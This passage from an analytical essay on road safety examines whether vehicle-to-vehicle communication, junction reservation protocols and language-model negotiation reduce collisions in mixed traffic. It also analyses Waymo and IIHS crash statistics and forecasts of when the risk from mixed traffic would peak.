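where k₁ and k₂ are how strongly it responds to each error. The target gap is a fixed distance plus h seconds of travel at the car's own speed. If brakes and engine respond instantly, the line is string stable only when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

If the car keeps a fixed distance at all speeds, h is zero and the condition fails, whatever the values of k₁ and k₂. If it keeps a time gap, whether the condition holds depends on h, k₁ and k₂. For example, if k₁ is 0.25 and k₂ is 0.5, the car brakes at 1 m/s² when it is 4 metres too close or closing at 2 m/s, and h must be at least 1.46 seconds. At shorter time gaps, slow changes in speed grow as they pass down the line. Lyu and colleagues found the same tendency in self-driving cars, and groups of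 these cars made it worse.

If the software adds the reported acceleration of the car ahead to the formula, the line is stable for any time gap above zero. The follower no longer has to wait for an error and then brake harder to correct it. Radios, engines and brakes have delays, so the minimum gap in practice is above zero, but the advantage over radar alone remains.

Engineers have built such systems. The Dutch project Connect & Drive fitted cooperative cruise control to seven Toyota Prius cars in 2009 and 2010. In 2011, teams from universities and industry competed in the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, judged partly on how well their cars damped strong acceleration and braking. These trials are good evidence that cars can follow each other by radio outside a simulator. But they involved few vehicles in prepared situations, so they can't show how many collisions the method would prevent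 in ordinary traffic.

### A car hidden behind a truck

Shetty and colleagues work through a common case at an American junction. A self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A queue of vehicles facing it is waiting to turn left too, and a pickup truck in that queue hides the lane beyond. A lidar unit 30 centimetres above the roof of an average saloon car is about 1.7 metres off the ground. An average pickup is over 1.9 metres tall, so the lidar can't see over it.

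If the car pulls out, an approaching driver first sees it when 12 metres from the point where their paths cross. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop. The driver could stop in time only at 17 mph (27 km/h) or less.

The self-driving car could wait and watch the traffic until it was confident that few cars were coming. Shetty and colleagues calculated that it would have to see no oncoming cars for 443 seconds if it accepted a risk of about 14 in a million per turn, the same as at the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type. They required the car to be 99.99% sure, which is strict, but by the same method even 95% would take about 145 seconds, longer than most drivers behind would tolerate. They also assumed that the car had no earlier record of traffic at the junction, though a fleet that passed every day would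 have one.

The oncoming driver in this example is human. If the oncoming car also drives itself, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop within 12 metres from about 42 km/h, even without radio. That is just enough for the original example. From 50 km/h, it would still be travelling at about 30 km/h when it reached the point where the paths cross.

With radio, the cars can avoid the emergency. The oncoming car broadcasts its position and speed, and the turning car receives them long before the other car comes into view. The turning car has to cover roughly 12 metres from a standstill to clear the lane, which takes 2.8 seconds at an acceleration of 3 m/s². A car approaching at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in that time, so the turning car should go only if the other car is farther away than 39 metres plus a safety margin. NHTSA estimates that the radio range is 300 metres or more,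 far more than the turn requires, although buildings and large vehicles can weaken the signal.

If the oncoming car has no radio, another vehicle or a roadside sensor has to report it. Shetty and colleagues recommend a roadside sensor, placed 56 metres back for traffic at 30 mph, that would detect any kind of car.

### Reserving a place at a junction

Knowing where the other car is does not settle who goes first. Traffic lights settle it by stopping whole streams of cars at once. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed that self-driving cars should instead book space in the junction, much as people book hotel rooms. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, handles the bookings:

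1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has reserved any of these tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. The car slows down and asks again.
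4. If all the tiles are free, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation, which also sets the car's lanes and its acceleration while crossing.
5. The car crosses as instructed and reports that it has finished. If it finds on the way that it can't arrive on time, it cancels.

For example, suppose each tile is 3 metres across. A car 4.5 metres long that crosses at 15 m/s occupies each tile for half a second. A second car can use the same tile immediately afterwards, so streams of cars from different directions can cross without stopping. The timing has to be accurate, because a car at that speed travels the length of a tile in 0.2 seconds.

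Dresner and Stone designed the system so that a lost message causes delay rather than a collision. A car may not enter the junction without a confirmation, so if its request or the reply goes missing, it asks again. The researchers' goal was that cars following the protocol should never collide in the junction, except after a "gross vehicle malfunction" or an extraordinary event such as a natural disaster. They tested the system in a simulator that assumed cars do not skid, so a lack of collisions there confirms that the logic works but cannot show how often cars would collide at real junctions.

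The system needed several corrections before it worked efficiently. In an early version, cars had to cross at constant speed, so a car that had slowed down had to crawl across, which delayed others and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. Later versions let cars accelerate inside the junction. Cars further back in a queue also reserved tiles that the car at the front needed, so the manager began to favour requests from cars closer to the junction.

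In this design, cars communicate with the junction rather than with each other, so it is not strictly V2V, and every junction would need equipment. Dresner, Stone and Van Middlesworth (2009), in *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, later proposed a protocol for junctions without a manager. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a study of how cars can get out of a deadlock, describes another in which cars use V2V to settle priority based on traffic and how long each has waited. Such protocols would matter a great deal for safety if they worked on real roads, because junctions account for 25% to 45% of all collisions, according to Dresner and Stone.

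### Agreeing on a merge

Merging onto a motorway requires a similar decision, but without fixed paths or a natural place to wait. The merging car needs enough room ahead in case the car in front brakes to a stop, and enough behind in case the following driver speeds up before noticing it. Shetty and colleagues compared the gaps needed for a safe merge with recorded traffic on US Highway 101. Between 8:05 and 8:20 in the morning, when traffic in the merging lane moved at 25 mph, the typical gap was 36 metres. A merge needed 84 metres to be safe in the worst case, and still needed 46 metres if only the car in front misbehaved.

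They concluded that cars must either communicate or predict each other's behaviour and sometimes get it wrong. However, the 84 metres depends heavily on the assumption that a human driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. If the merging and following cars both drive themselves and react in 0.3 seconds, the same formula gives about 14 metres, or 11 if the following car agrees not to accelerate. By these figures, two self-driving cars could merge safely in the recorded traffic without communicating, though they might have to brake hard if they misjudged each other.

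An agreement helps mainly by making this emergency braking less likely. A car that might brake or accelerate at 2 m/s² over the next three seconds could end up anywhere within 9 metres ahead of or behind the position expected at constant speed. A better sensor doesn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about what the car will do, not where it is. If the car broadcasts its planned path, the only remaining error is how far it departs from the plan. This is why sharing intentions raised the success rate of lane changes so much in the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues.

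Without messages, a car's software can treat another car as an opponent in a game. Lu, Tian and Lin (2025), in *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, describe the drawbacks of two standard approaches. If one car leads and the other responds, the result depends on guessing the other's driving style correctly. If each car chooses its best reply to the other, merging cars may both become too cautious and hold up traffic. Their method, in which cars adapt using past results, produced fewer collisions in simulation than either approach. Better prediction can therefore also reduce collisions, so the benefit of V2V should be measured against cars that already predict well without it.

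### Cars that negotiate in words

Fixed protocols cover only situations that their designers foresaw. Several groups have recently tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a more flexible way for cars to settle conflicts. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that plain language would let cars from different makers understand each other even if their sensors and software differ, let human drivers take part, and leave a record of why each car acted as it did.

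Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest collision figures in *CoopReflect*. They built simulated traffic situations likely to cause accidents and had language models drive the cars. Every half second of simulated time, each model chose an action, such as slowing down, and could send a message in English. After a failed run, the models held a "debriefing", in which they discussed what had gone wrong and agreed on a strategy for next time. The table gives the average share of cars that ended in a collision.

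| Situation | Best silent drivers | Untrained drivers that talk | Drivers that talk, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 62% | 91% | 1% |
| Left turn with a blocked view | 64% | 86% | 7% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 15% | 67% | 7% |
| Leaving a motorway | 33% | 53% | 18% |

The best silent drivers in the table had also learned from their own failures, so they make a tougher comparison than untrained ones. Sending messages helped most when one car could see what another couldn't. Without good training, it did harm on the motorway, where collisions among untrained drivers trying to leave rose from 33% to 53%. Some messages were unhelpful, and sometimes a car received a sensible message but still took the wrong action. Even after debriefing, results for leaving the motorway varied widely between training runs.

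The experiment shows that the same cars, in the same situations, can go from crashing often to crashing rarely once they learn what to tell each other. The percentages are a poor guide to absolute risk, though, because the situations were deliberately dangerous. The silent driver also crashed in most blocked left turns, which makes it far worse than any self-driving car on the road, and the simulator gave each model an accurate written description of everything in its line of sight. A later section examines how much a competent driver would gain.

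*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested negotiation among two to eight simulated cars with conflicting routes through junctions, merges and lane changes. The software first groups cars whose planned paths may cross. The cars in each group then take turns stating their own plans or making requests of the others. After each round, an evaluator scores the combined plan for agreement, safety and efficiency, and passes its criticisms to the next round. Separate software drives the cars throughout, so a slow negotiation doesn't leave a car without control.

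The cars completed 80% of the 92 test tasks without a fault when they negotiated, and 13% when they didn't. Without the grouping step, the cars kept stopping and covered only about a tenth of their routes. But a simple method based on traffic rules reached 72%, so most of the benefit may come from having any clear rule about who goes first. Negotiation and rules did equally well at junctions, but negotiation succeeded in 50% of lane-change tasks, compared with 25% for rules. The tests penalised collisions, but the results don't include how often they happened, so the success rates can't be converted into collision rates.

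*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which each car proposes several plans at a time instead of one. This avoids a common stalemate in which each car keeps telling the other to yield. In a comparison of negotiations alone, 86% ended in agreement, up from 34% with a single plan. Driving improved much less. The cars completed 81% of tasks without a fault, compared with 80% for the earlier system. Their rate fell to 67% when the researchers added pedestrians and cyclists. Some failures were timeouts, but others were collisions between vehicles.

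The other obstacle is slow negotiation. An average negotiation in the newer system took 9.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 132 metres. That may be acceptable for a merge planned well ahead, but it is too slow when something runs into the road. Cui and colleagues' system also needed about 10 seconds of computing per decision, until they trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drivers and cut the time to under half a second. The smaller model had no collisions in the blocked left turn and collided in 3% of cases when leaving the motorway.

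Their drivers also gradually replaced full sentences with short signals such as "hold" and "go". This weakens the case for natural language between machines, since a standard message could carry the same signals in a few bytes. Language may be more useful for working out what cars need to communicate, or for including people. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* notes that language makes a car's intentions easier for others to inspect, but that real use would still require separate safety checks and agreement between cars on timing and the state of the road.

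### Collisions that would remain

A car whose brakes fail can warn nearby cars within a tenth of a second, but they can avoid it only if they have enough room. A car crossing a reservation junction at 15 m/s needs about 16 metres to stop after a warning, so it could hit a car that breaks down closer than that. Dresner and Stone's junction manager can send an emergency-stop message in such cases, and their 2008 paper *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* is devoted to the problem.

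Ice similarly undermines the braking calculation. Suppose the front car brakes on dry road at 8 m/s² while the car behind, on ice, brakes at only 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, the rear car needs 169 metres more than the front car to stop, compared with 19 in the earlier example. A car that begins to slip can warn everyone behind it, which could prevent many winter collisions, but the warning comes too late for the first car to reach the ice and for cars already too close to it.

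Other road users will also cause some collisions between communicating cars. If a child runs into the road, a car may have to swerve into a lane it had agreed to leave to another car. A message gives that other car a little more time to react, but not necessarily enough.

Shared software errors are harder to assess. Suppose each of two cars makes a dangerous misjudgement in one encounter out of 10,000, and either car can prevent a collision by judging correctly. If their errors are independent, both fail in only one encounter out of 100 million. If the cars run the same software and the same situation confuses both, they can fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. V2V communication does not help if both cars rely on the same faulty map, because they can then agree on a plan that makes them collide.

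## The case that a self-driving car's own sensors are enough

As long as self-driving cars are scarce, nearly every vehicle they meet has a human driver, and most of those vehicles have no V2V radio. Good sensors and careful driving work in all of these encounters, starting with the first self-driving car. People who think on-board sensors are enough can accept that V2V messages could prevent some collisions, but they claim that most of the safety benefit doesn't depend on those messages.

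Waymo has built its service around its cars' own sensors. Its published sensor list has no V2V radio, and it cites how often its cars crash as evidence that they are "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate". In unusual situations, the cars can ask a human agent at Waymo for more information, but this link doesn't connect them to other cars.

Waymo's choice is weak evidence that V2V has no value. Its cars hardly ever meet another car with a V2V radio, so the company would gain little from fitting them today, even if it might gain more later.

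### The argument against waiting

A well-known version of this view is older than most driverless taxis. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at the American think tank, on how safe self-driving cars should be before people can buy them. They modelled 500 possible futures, including these two:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
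|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars in this example also improve and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves argued that self-driving software learns from experience, so cars that drive more miles get safer sooner. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined, and in the short run in most of them.

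RAND's model seems to treat mixed traffic as adding no danger of its own. RAND says its eight variables affect the safety and use of self-driving cars and of other cars, which suggests that the model has one crash rate for each type of car, rather than one for each type of encounter. If so, total deaths follow a straight line like the one in Levitt and Porter's simplest model, and any self-driving car safer than the average driver reduces them. The study therefore can't show that m is below h, but if it is, the study is a good argument about timing.

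Kalra thought the right time for companies to release self-driving cars was probably somewhere between when they were "just better than average" and when they were nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

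### The crash record

There is now enough driverless traffic to estimate m from crashes instead of assuming it. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American companies to report crashes of their self-driving cars. These reports are hard to compare with police records of human drivers' crashes, because until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police.

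Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, tried to make the two comparable. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving or were not really crashes, which left 736. For each of these, they read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. Only 159 crashes passed this test, and 64 of them involved a driverless Waymo.

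Waymo is the only company that publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for its cars. They compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas over roughly the same years. They left out motorways because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time. Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

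| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate as a fraction of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| One vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Two vehicles | 51 | 0.36 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Three or more vehicles | 9 | 0.28 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
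| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The two rows on rear-end collisions cover only crashes between two vehicles. Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure rests on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The interval for that ratio extends slightly above 1, so there may be no real difference. The result is still useful evidence about mixed traffic, because the ratio would probably be well above 1 if Waymos often braked where the driver behind didn't expect it.

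The Waymo was stopped before 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged that it was not the main contributor to 54 of them. In many of these cases, a radio in the Waymo could have done little unless the other vehicle had one too. However, the researchers had to rely on Waymo's own accounts, some of which lacked detail.

The result also depends on which crashes the researchers dismissed as too minor. Driverless Waymos had 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Counting all of them would put Waymo above the human rate of police-reported crashes, but the comparison would be unfair because it would include Waymo's scrapes and leave out everyone else's. The crash reports allow a rough check because they mention the police for 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. If these percentages apply to driverless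 Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. That would raise the overall ratio from 0.32 to about 0.41, which is still far below 1.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because crash rates are generally higher in denser areas. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas.

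### An estimate of m/h

In 2024, driverless Waymos covered about 0.05% of the miles driven in the four areas, and 0.13% in and around San Francisco, so nearly every vehicle they met had a human driver. With even mixing, a self-driving car's rate of collisions with other vehicles is proportional to (1−p)m + pa, and a human driver's is proportional to (1−p)h + pm. Here p is the self-driving share of miles, and a, m and h are the chances of a collision when two self-driving cars meet, when a self-driving car meets a human driver, and when two human drivers meet. When p is close to zero, the ratio of the first rate to the second is very nearly m/h. Even if two Waymos were ten times as likely to collide in an encounter as a Waymo and a human driver, the ratio would be only about 1% higher at a share of 0.13%.

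The calculation works only if both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Waymo gives an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a self-driving car's record with the first rate would make the car look twice as dangerous as it was. Teoh and colleagues counted every driver involved, so their ratio avoids this error.

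The headline ratio of 0.32 includes crashes with only one vehicle, which have nothing to do with encounters. The ratio for two-vehicle crashes, 0.36, is a better estimate of m/h. With h set to 1, the starting slope is

2(m−h) = 2(0.36 − 1) = −1.28

so collisions between vehicles fall by nearly 1.3% when the first 1% of traffic becomes self-driving. For a fleet like Waymo's there is no initial worsening, and therefore no break-even share for V2V to bring forward. If such cars made up 10% of traffic, collisions between vehicles would be about 12% lower. Cutting a from 0.36 to zero at that point would add less than half a percentage point.

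A ratio of 0.36 is lower than error-free driving alone would produce. In Levitt and Porter's additive model, a car that never made a mistake, but was no better than people at avoiding other people's mistakes, would have an m of half h. Waymos seem to do better than that, which suggests they avoid some collisions that other drivers would have caused. The margin is small, though, and if the police-based check above applied equally to two-vehicle crashes, the ratio would rise to about 0.47.

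The estimate applies to a narrow range of driving conditions. About 94% of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 40 mph or less, and none of the cities gets much snow. The data can't be used to estimate m/h on motorways, where reaction delays and following distances matter most.

The estimate also doesn't apply to other companies. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 reportable driverless crashes before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Side impacts made up 29% of them, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its m was above or below h.

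### Waymo's newest figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% fewer, as were crashes in which an airbag opened. Waymo also splits the injury crashes by type:

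| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The first row weakens one of the main examples used to support V2V, a car hidden by another vehicle at a junction. Without a V2V radio, Waymos avoid nearly all the injury crashes expected at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction of 61% in side-impact and angle crashes, but they also counted crashes without injuries. The crash counts don't measure delay. A car can avoid a collision by waiting a minute for a clear view, and V2V might make that wait unnecessary.

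Front-to-rear collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. If the pattern IIHS found still holds, another driver ran into the Waymo in most of them, so reducing injury crashes further depends increasingly on the vehicle behind.

Waymo's percentages depend heavily on its estimate of the human rate. It raises that estimate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but its estimates of the human rate are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human estimates differ. The general conclusion holds under either benchmark,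 but the exact percentages are less reliable than they appear.

### Collisions between two driverless cars

The record so far concerns m. To estimate a, one would need collisions between two self-driving cars, and public sources describe only a few:

- **April and May 2023.** Cruise cars sideswiped each other in two minor incidents, according to Teoh and colleagues.
- **Early 2025 or before.** Waymo (2025) mentions a crash report that involves two of its cars, one of them in a valid parking space.
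- **June 2025, Mesa, Arizona.** A passenger opened the door of a moving Waymo, and the door hit the mirror of another Waymo that had stopped. The account comes from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11224*, a copy of a federal crash report.
- **July 2025, Phoenix.** Two Waymos collided in a car park, where one had just reversed out of its space, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11424*.
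- **December 2025, San Francisco.** Two empty Waymos touched at low speed on a dead-end street. A company statement in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* puts this down to a multi-point turn. A third Waymo got stuck behind them, as Landymore, in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, describes.
- **16 November 2026, Phoenix.** An SUV hit a Waymo at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person suffered life-threatening injuries and two others had lesser ones, Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports.

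The only serious crash on this list began with a human driver, so it counts as a mixed encounter. Sharing planned movements might have prevented the contacts in the car park and on the dead-end street, where two cars were manoeuvring in a small space. But both cars belonged to the same company, which could in principle coordinate them through its own network without V2V radio. A message between cars would probably not have stopped the passenger from opening the door.

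These cases do not give a reliable value of a. The list is probably incomplete, because the federal database has no identifier that links all the self-driving vehicles in one crash. Since June 2025, companies also no longer have to report every minor contact, although they must still report a crash in which their car strikes another vehicle. Estimating a also requires the number of times Waymos meet each other, which Waymo does not publish.

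Even a complete list would show little so far. Suppose that one in every 500 of a Waymo's encounters is with another Waymo, and that two Waymos collide as often per encounter as two human drivers do. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in 2.82 two-vehicle crashes per million miles. Over 271 million miles, that rate implies

271 × 2.82 ÷ 500 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.8

collisions between Waymos that were serious enough for a police report. The final division by 2 is there because each collision involves two of them. If one encounter in 100 was with another Waymo, the answer would be about four. A near-absence of serious collisions is therefore what one would expect even if a were as high as h.

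At one encounter in 500, Waymos would have to drive about a billion miles without any such collision to show with 95% confidence that a is below h, and ten billion to show that it is below a tenth of h. Larger and denser fleets would need fewer miles because their cars would meet each other more often.

### Objections to the safety record

Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. IIHS is also dissatisfied with the public data, despite its favourable results. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The institute wants all companies to publish their mileage. Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles'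 blind spot*, and already lets anyone download its mileage and crash lists.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating them does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are, which is also the comparison needed for m/h. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a tougher standard, human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymos had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. But people driving newer cars may also be drunk, tired or distracted, so the study answers only part of the objection.

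Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good reply on injuries, but empty trips also add traffic. If a Waymo drove two miles for every mile of human driving it replaced, the reduction in two-vehicle collisions would shrink from 64% to 28%, and at 2.8 miles it would disappear. Human ride-hailing drivers also travel empty between passengers, so the loss should be smaller where Waymos replace them rather than private cars.

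There is also too little evidence to compare death rates firmly. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a firm comparison. Averages can also obscure a fault that rarely matters. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in how the cars responded after detecting the water, so a radio warning about the flood might not have helped.

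Crashes that a Waymo helps to cause without touching anyone are the most important omission for the arithmetic. Waymo leaves them out because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nobody hit. That makes the comparison fair, but these crashes are between human drivers, so they would raise h rather than m. Two federal crash reports describe possible examples. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, one SUV ran into another at the back of a queue stopped behind a stationary Waymo. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11997*, an SUV and a pickup truck collided in San Francisco while a Waymo was stationary in its lane. Neither report establishes that the Waymo was to blame.

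The IIHS rates imply that replacing a human driver with a Waymo prevents 2.82 − 1.02 = 1.8 two-vehicle collisions per million miles. To cancel that benefit, Waymos would have to set off 1.8 extra collisions between other drivers per million miles, nearly twice the number they have themselves. That seems unlikely, but the federal reports can't rule it out, because a company reports such a crash only if it finds out about it. A better test would compare crashes among human drivers on similar streets with many Waymos and with few.

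## The case that mixed traffic gets worse before it gets better

Waymo earned its good safety record in cities where most human drivers seldom encounter one of its cars. Some people expect trouble once these encounters become routine. Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan gave an early warning in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015), concluding that safety might worsen while self-driving and conventional cars share the road, "at least for the conventional vehicles".

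Their main concern was that drivers depend on knowing what other drivers are likely to do. They had found earlier that in several types of two-vehicle crash, crashes between two men were rarer than expected and crashes between two women more common, which they took as a hint that men predict other men better than women predict other women. They also worried about the loss of eye contact. Mixed traffic would last for decades, because the average American car was then 11.4 years old and some people might never want to give up driving.

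These are reasons why the mixed collision rate, m, might exceed the human one, h, but they don't show that it does. The figures on men and women are weak support, because men and women may also drive at different times and places. Sivak and Schoettle themselves wrote that the size of the effect was still unknown.

In the pair model, the risk to conventional vehicles is a human driver's own collision rate, (1−p)h + pm. If m exceeds h, this rate keeps rising as self-driving cars spread, for as long as anyone still drives. The earlier example had h = 1, m = 1.2 and a = 0.1. With those values, when 90% of cars drive themselves, total collisions are 69% lower than on all-human roads, but each remaining human driver collides 18% more often per encounter. Total collisions can therefore fall while people who keep driving face a lasting increase in risk. If m is below h, as in Waymo's record, human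 drivers' collision rate falls from the start.

### Where the trouble would peak

Changing Lanes' *The 50% Problem* (2025), an essay by Andrew Miller, who has co-written a book on automated driving, makes a more specific forecast:

| Automated share of traffic | What Miller expects |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Human habits govern the road, and problems are isolated |
| 30–45% | Too few human drivers to set the norms, too few automated cars to coordinate |
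| 45–55% | "Peak chaos", with no single way of driving in charge |
| 60–70% | Coordination between machines sets new rules |

In Miller's opening example, two human drivers and two robotaxis arrive together at a four-way stop. One person waves or edges forward, the robotaxis wait until the right of way is clear, and sooner or later an impatient driver behind them tries to overtake. Near the midpoint, people would also have to guess whether the next car was a cautious robotaxi, a human driver, or a driver-assistance system about to hand control back to someone who wasn't paying attention. Miller counts driver-assistance systems toward his 50% midpoint, so it would arrive well before self-driving cars made up half of traffic.

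Salim Furth, replying in Market Urbanism's *The 5% problem* (2026), thinks the peak will be fairly flat, because the same situations arise at 25% as at 50%, only less often. He also thinks it will come early, because human drivers will learn. He compares this to cycling, where some drivers have no idea how to pass a cyclist in places with few of them, but everybody in the Netherlands knows how. Furth guesses that the worst might come when 5% of vehicles are self-driving and 20% of people are "still clueless". He offers to bet Miller a beer that collisions between humans and self-driving cars will peak in any given area before 25% of vehicles there are self-driving.

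The arithmetic supports Furth on how flat the curve is. Mixed encounters make up 42% of all encounters at a 30% share and 50% at a 50% share, so the end of Miller's calm period already has 84% as many as his peak. The curve is also symmetrical, so the figure is 42% again at a 70% share. If traffic is orderly by then, the reason can't be that mixed encounters have become rare.

If coordination involves more than two cars, as Miller could answer, the orderly stage would come later. If self-driving cars are spread evenly through traffic, the four cars at a four-way stop would all be self-driving 6% of the time when such cars make up 50% of traffic, 24% at 70% and 66% at 90%. A rule that needs every car to take part would therefore still fail at most such stops when self-driving cars were 70% of traffic.

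When collisions peak depends on which ones are counted. For all collisions between vehicles, the peak given earlier, (m−h)/(2m−h−a), falls at 50% only if a = h, meaning that self-driving cars hit each other as often as human drivers do and so gain nothing from coordination. Any benefit from coordination moves the peak earlier. If a is 0.5, for example, m would have to be at least 3.25 for total collisions to peak at 45% or later. Miller's forecast of both a peak midway through adoption and machines that coordinate well is therefore consistent only if coordination does nothing until self-driving cars are common, or if mixed encounters are extremely dangerous.

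The number of mixed collisions is proportional to p(1−p)m. If m is constant, it peaks when exactly 50% of cars are self-driving, whatever the value of a. V2V among self-driving cars changes only a, so it can't move that peak. Furth can win his bet only if m falls as the share of self-driving cars rises.

Both writers also shift between discussing collisions and discussing confusion. Miller calls the midpoint the most dangerous moment, yet most of his examples involve delay and annoyance, and he expects driving to become less pleasant rather than roads to become ungovernable. In one example, a Waymo got stuck behind a parked delivery van in San Francisco, but did not crash. A car that waits when it is unsure may cause a queue while preventing a collision.

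Some evidence suggests that disorder and safety can increase together. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation into Waymos that disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Meanwhile, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that injury crashes per mile in the IIHS study were 81% below the human rate. Blocking a fire engine can lead to deaths without appearing in any crash count, so the disorder matters in its own right, but it is poor evidence about m.

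### How fast people would have to learn

Mixed collisions stop rising when m falls at the same percentage rate as p(1−p) grows. At a 25% share of self-driving cars, m must fall by about 2.7% of its current value for each extra percentage point of share. If m fell at that pace from the beginning, it would have roughly halved by the time the share reached 25%. At a 5% share, the required pace is 19% per percentage point.

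Furth's own guess gives a simple learning curve. Suppose that nobody is used to self-driving cars at first, and that the fraction of human drivers who are still unused to them shrinks by the same factor with each percentage point, reaching 20% when the share is 5%. Suppose also that a driver who is unused to them has a mixed collision rate of 1.5, and an experienced one has a rate of 0.3. Then

m = 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.2^(p/5%)

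With h = 1 and a = 0.3, the results are:

| Self-driving share | Drivers still unused to them | m | Mixed collisions | All collisions between vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
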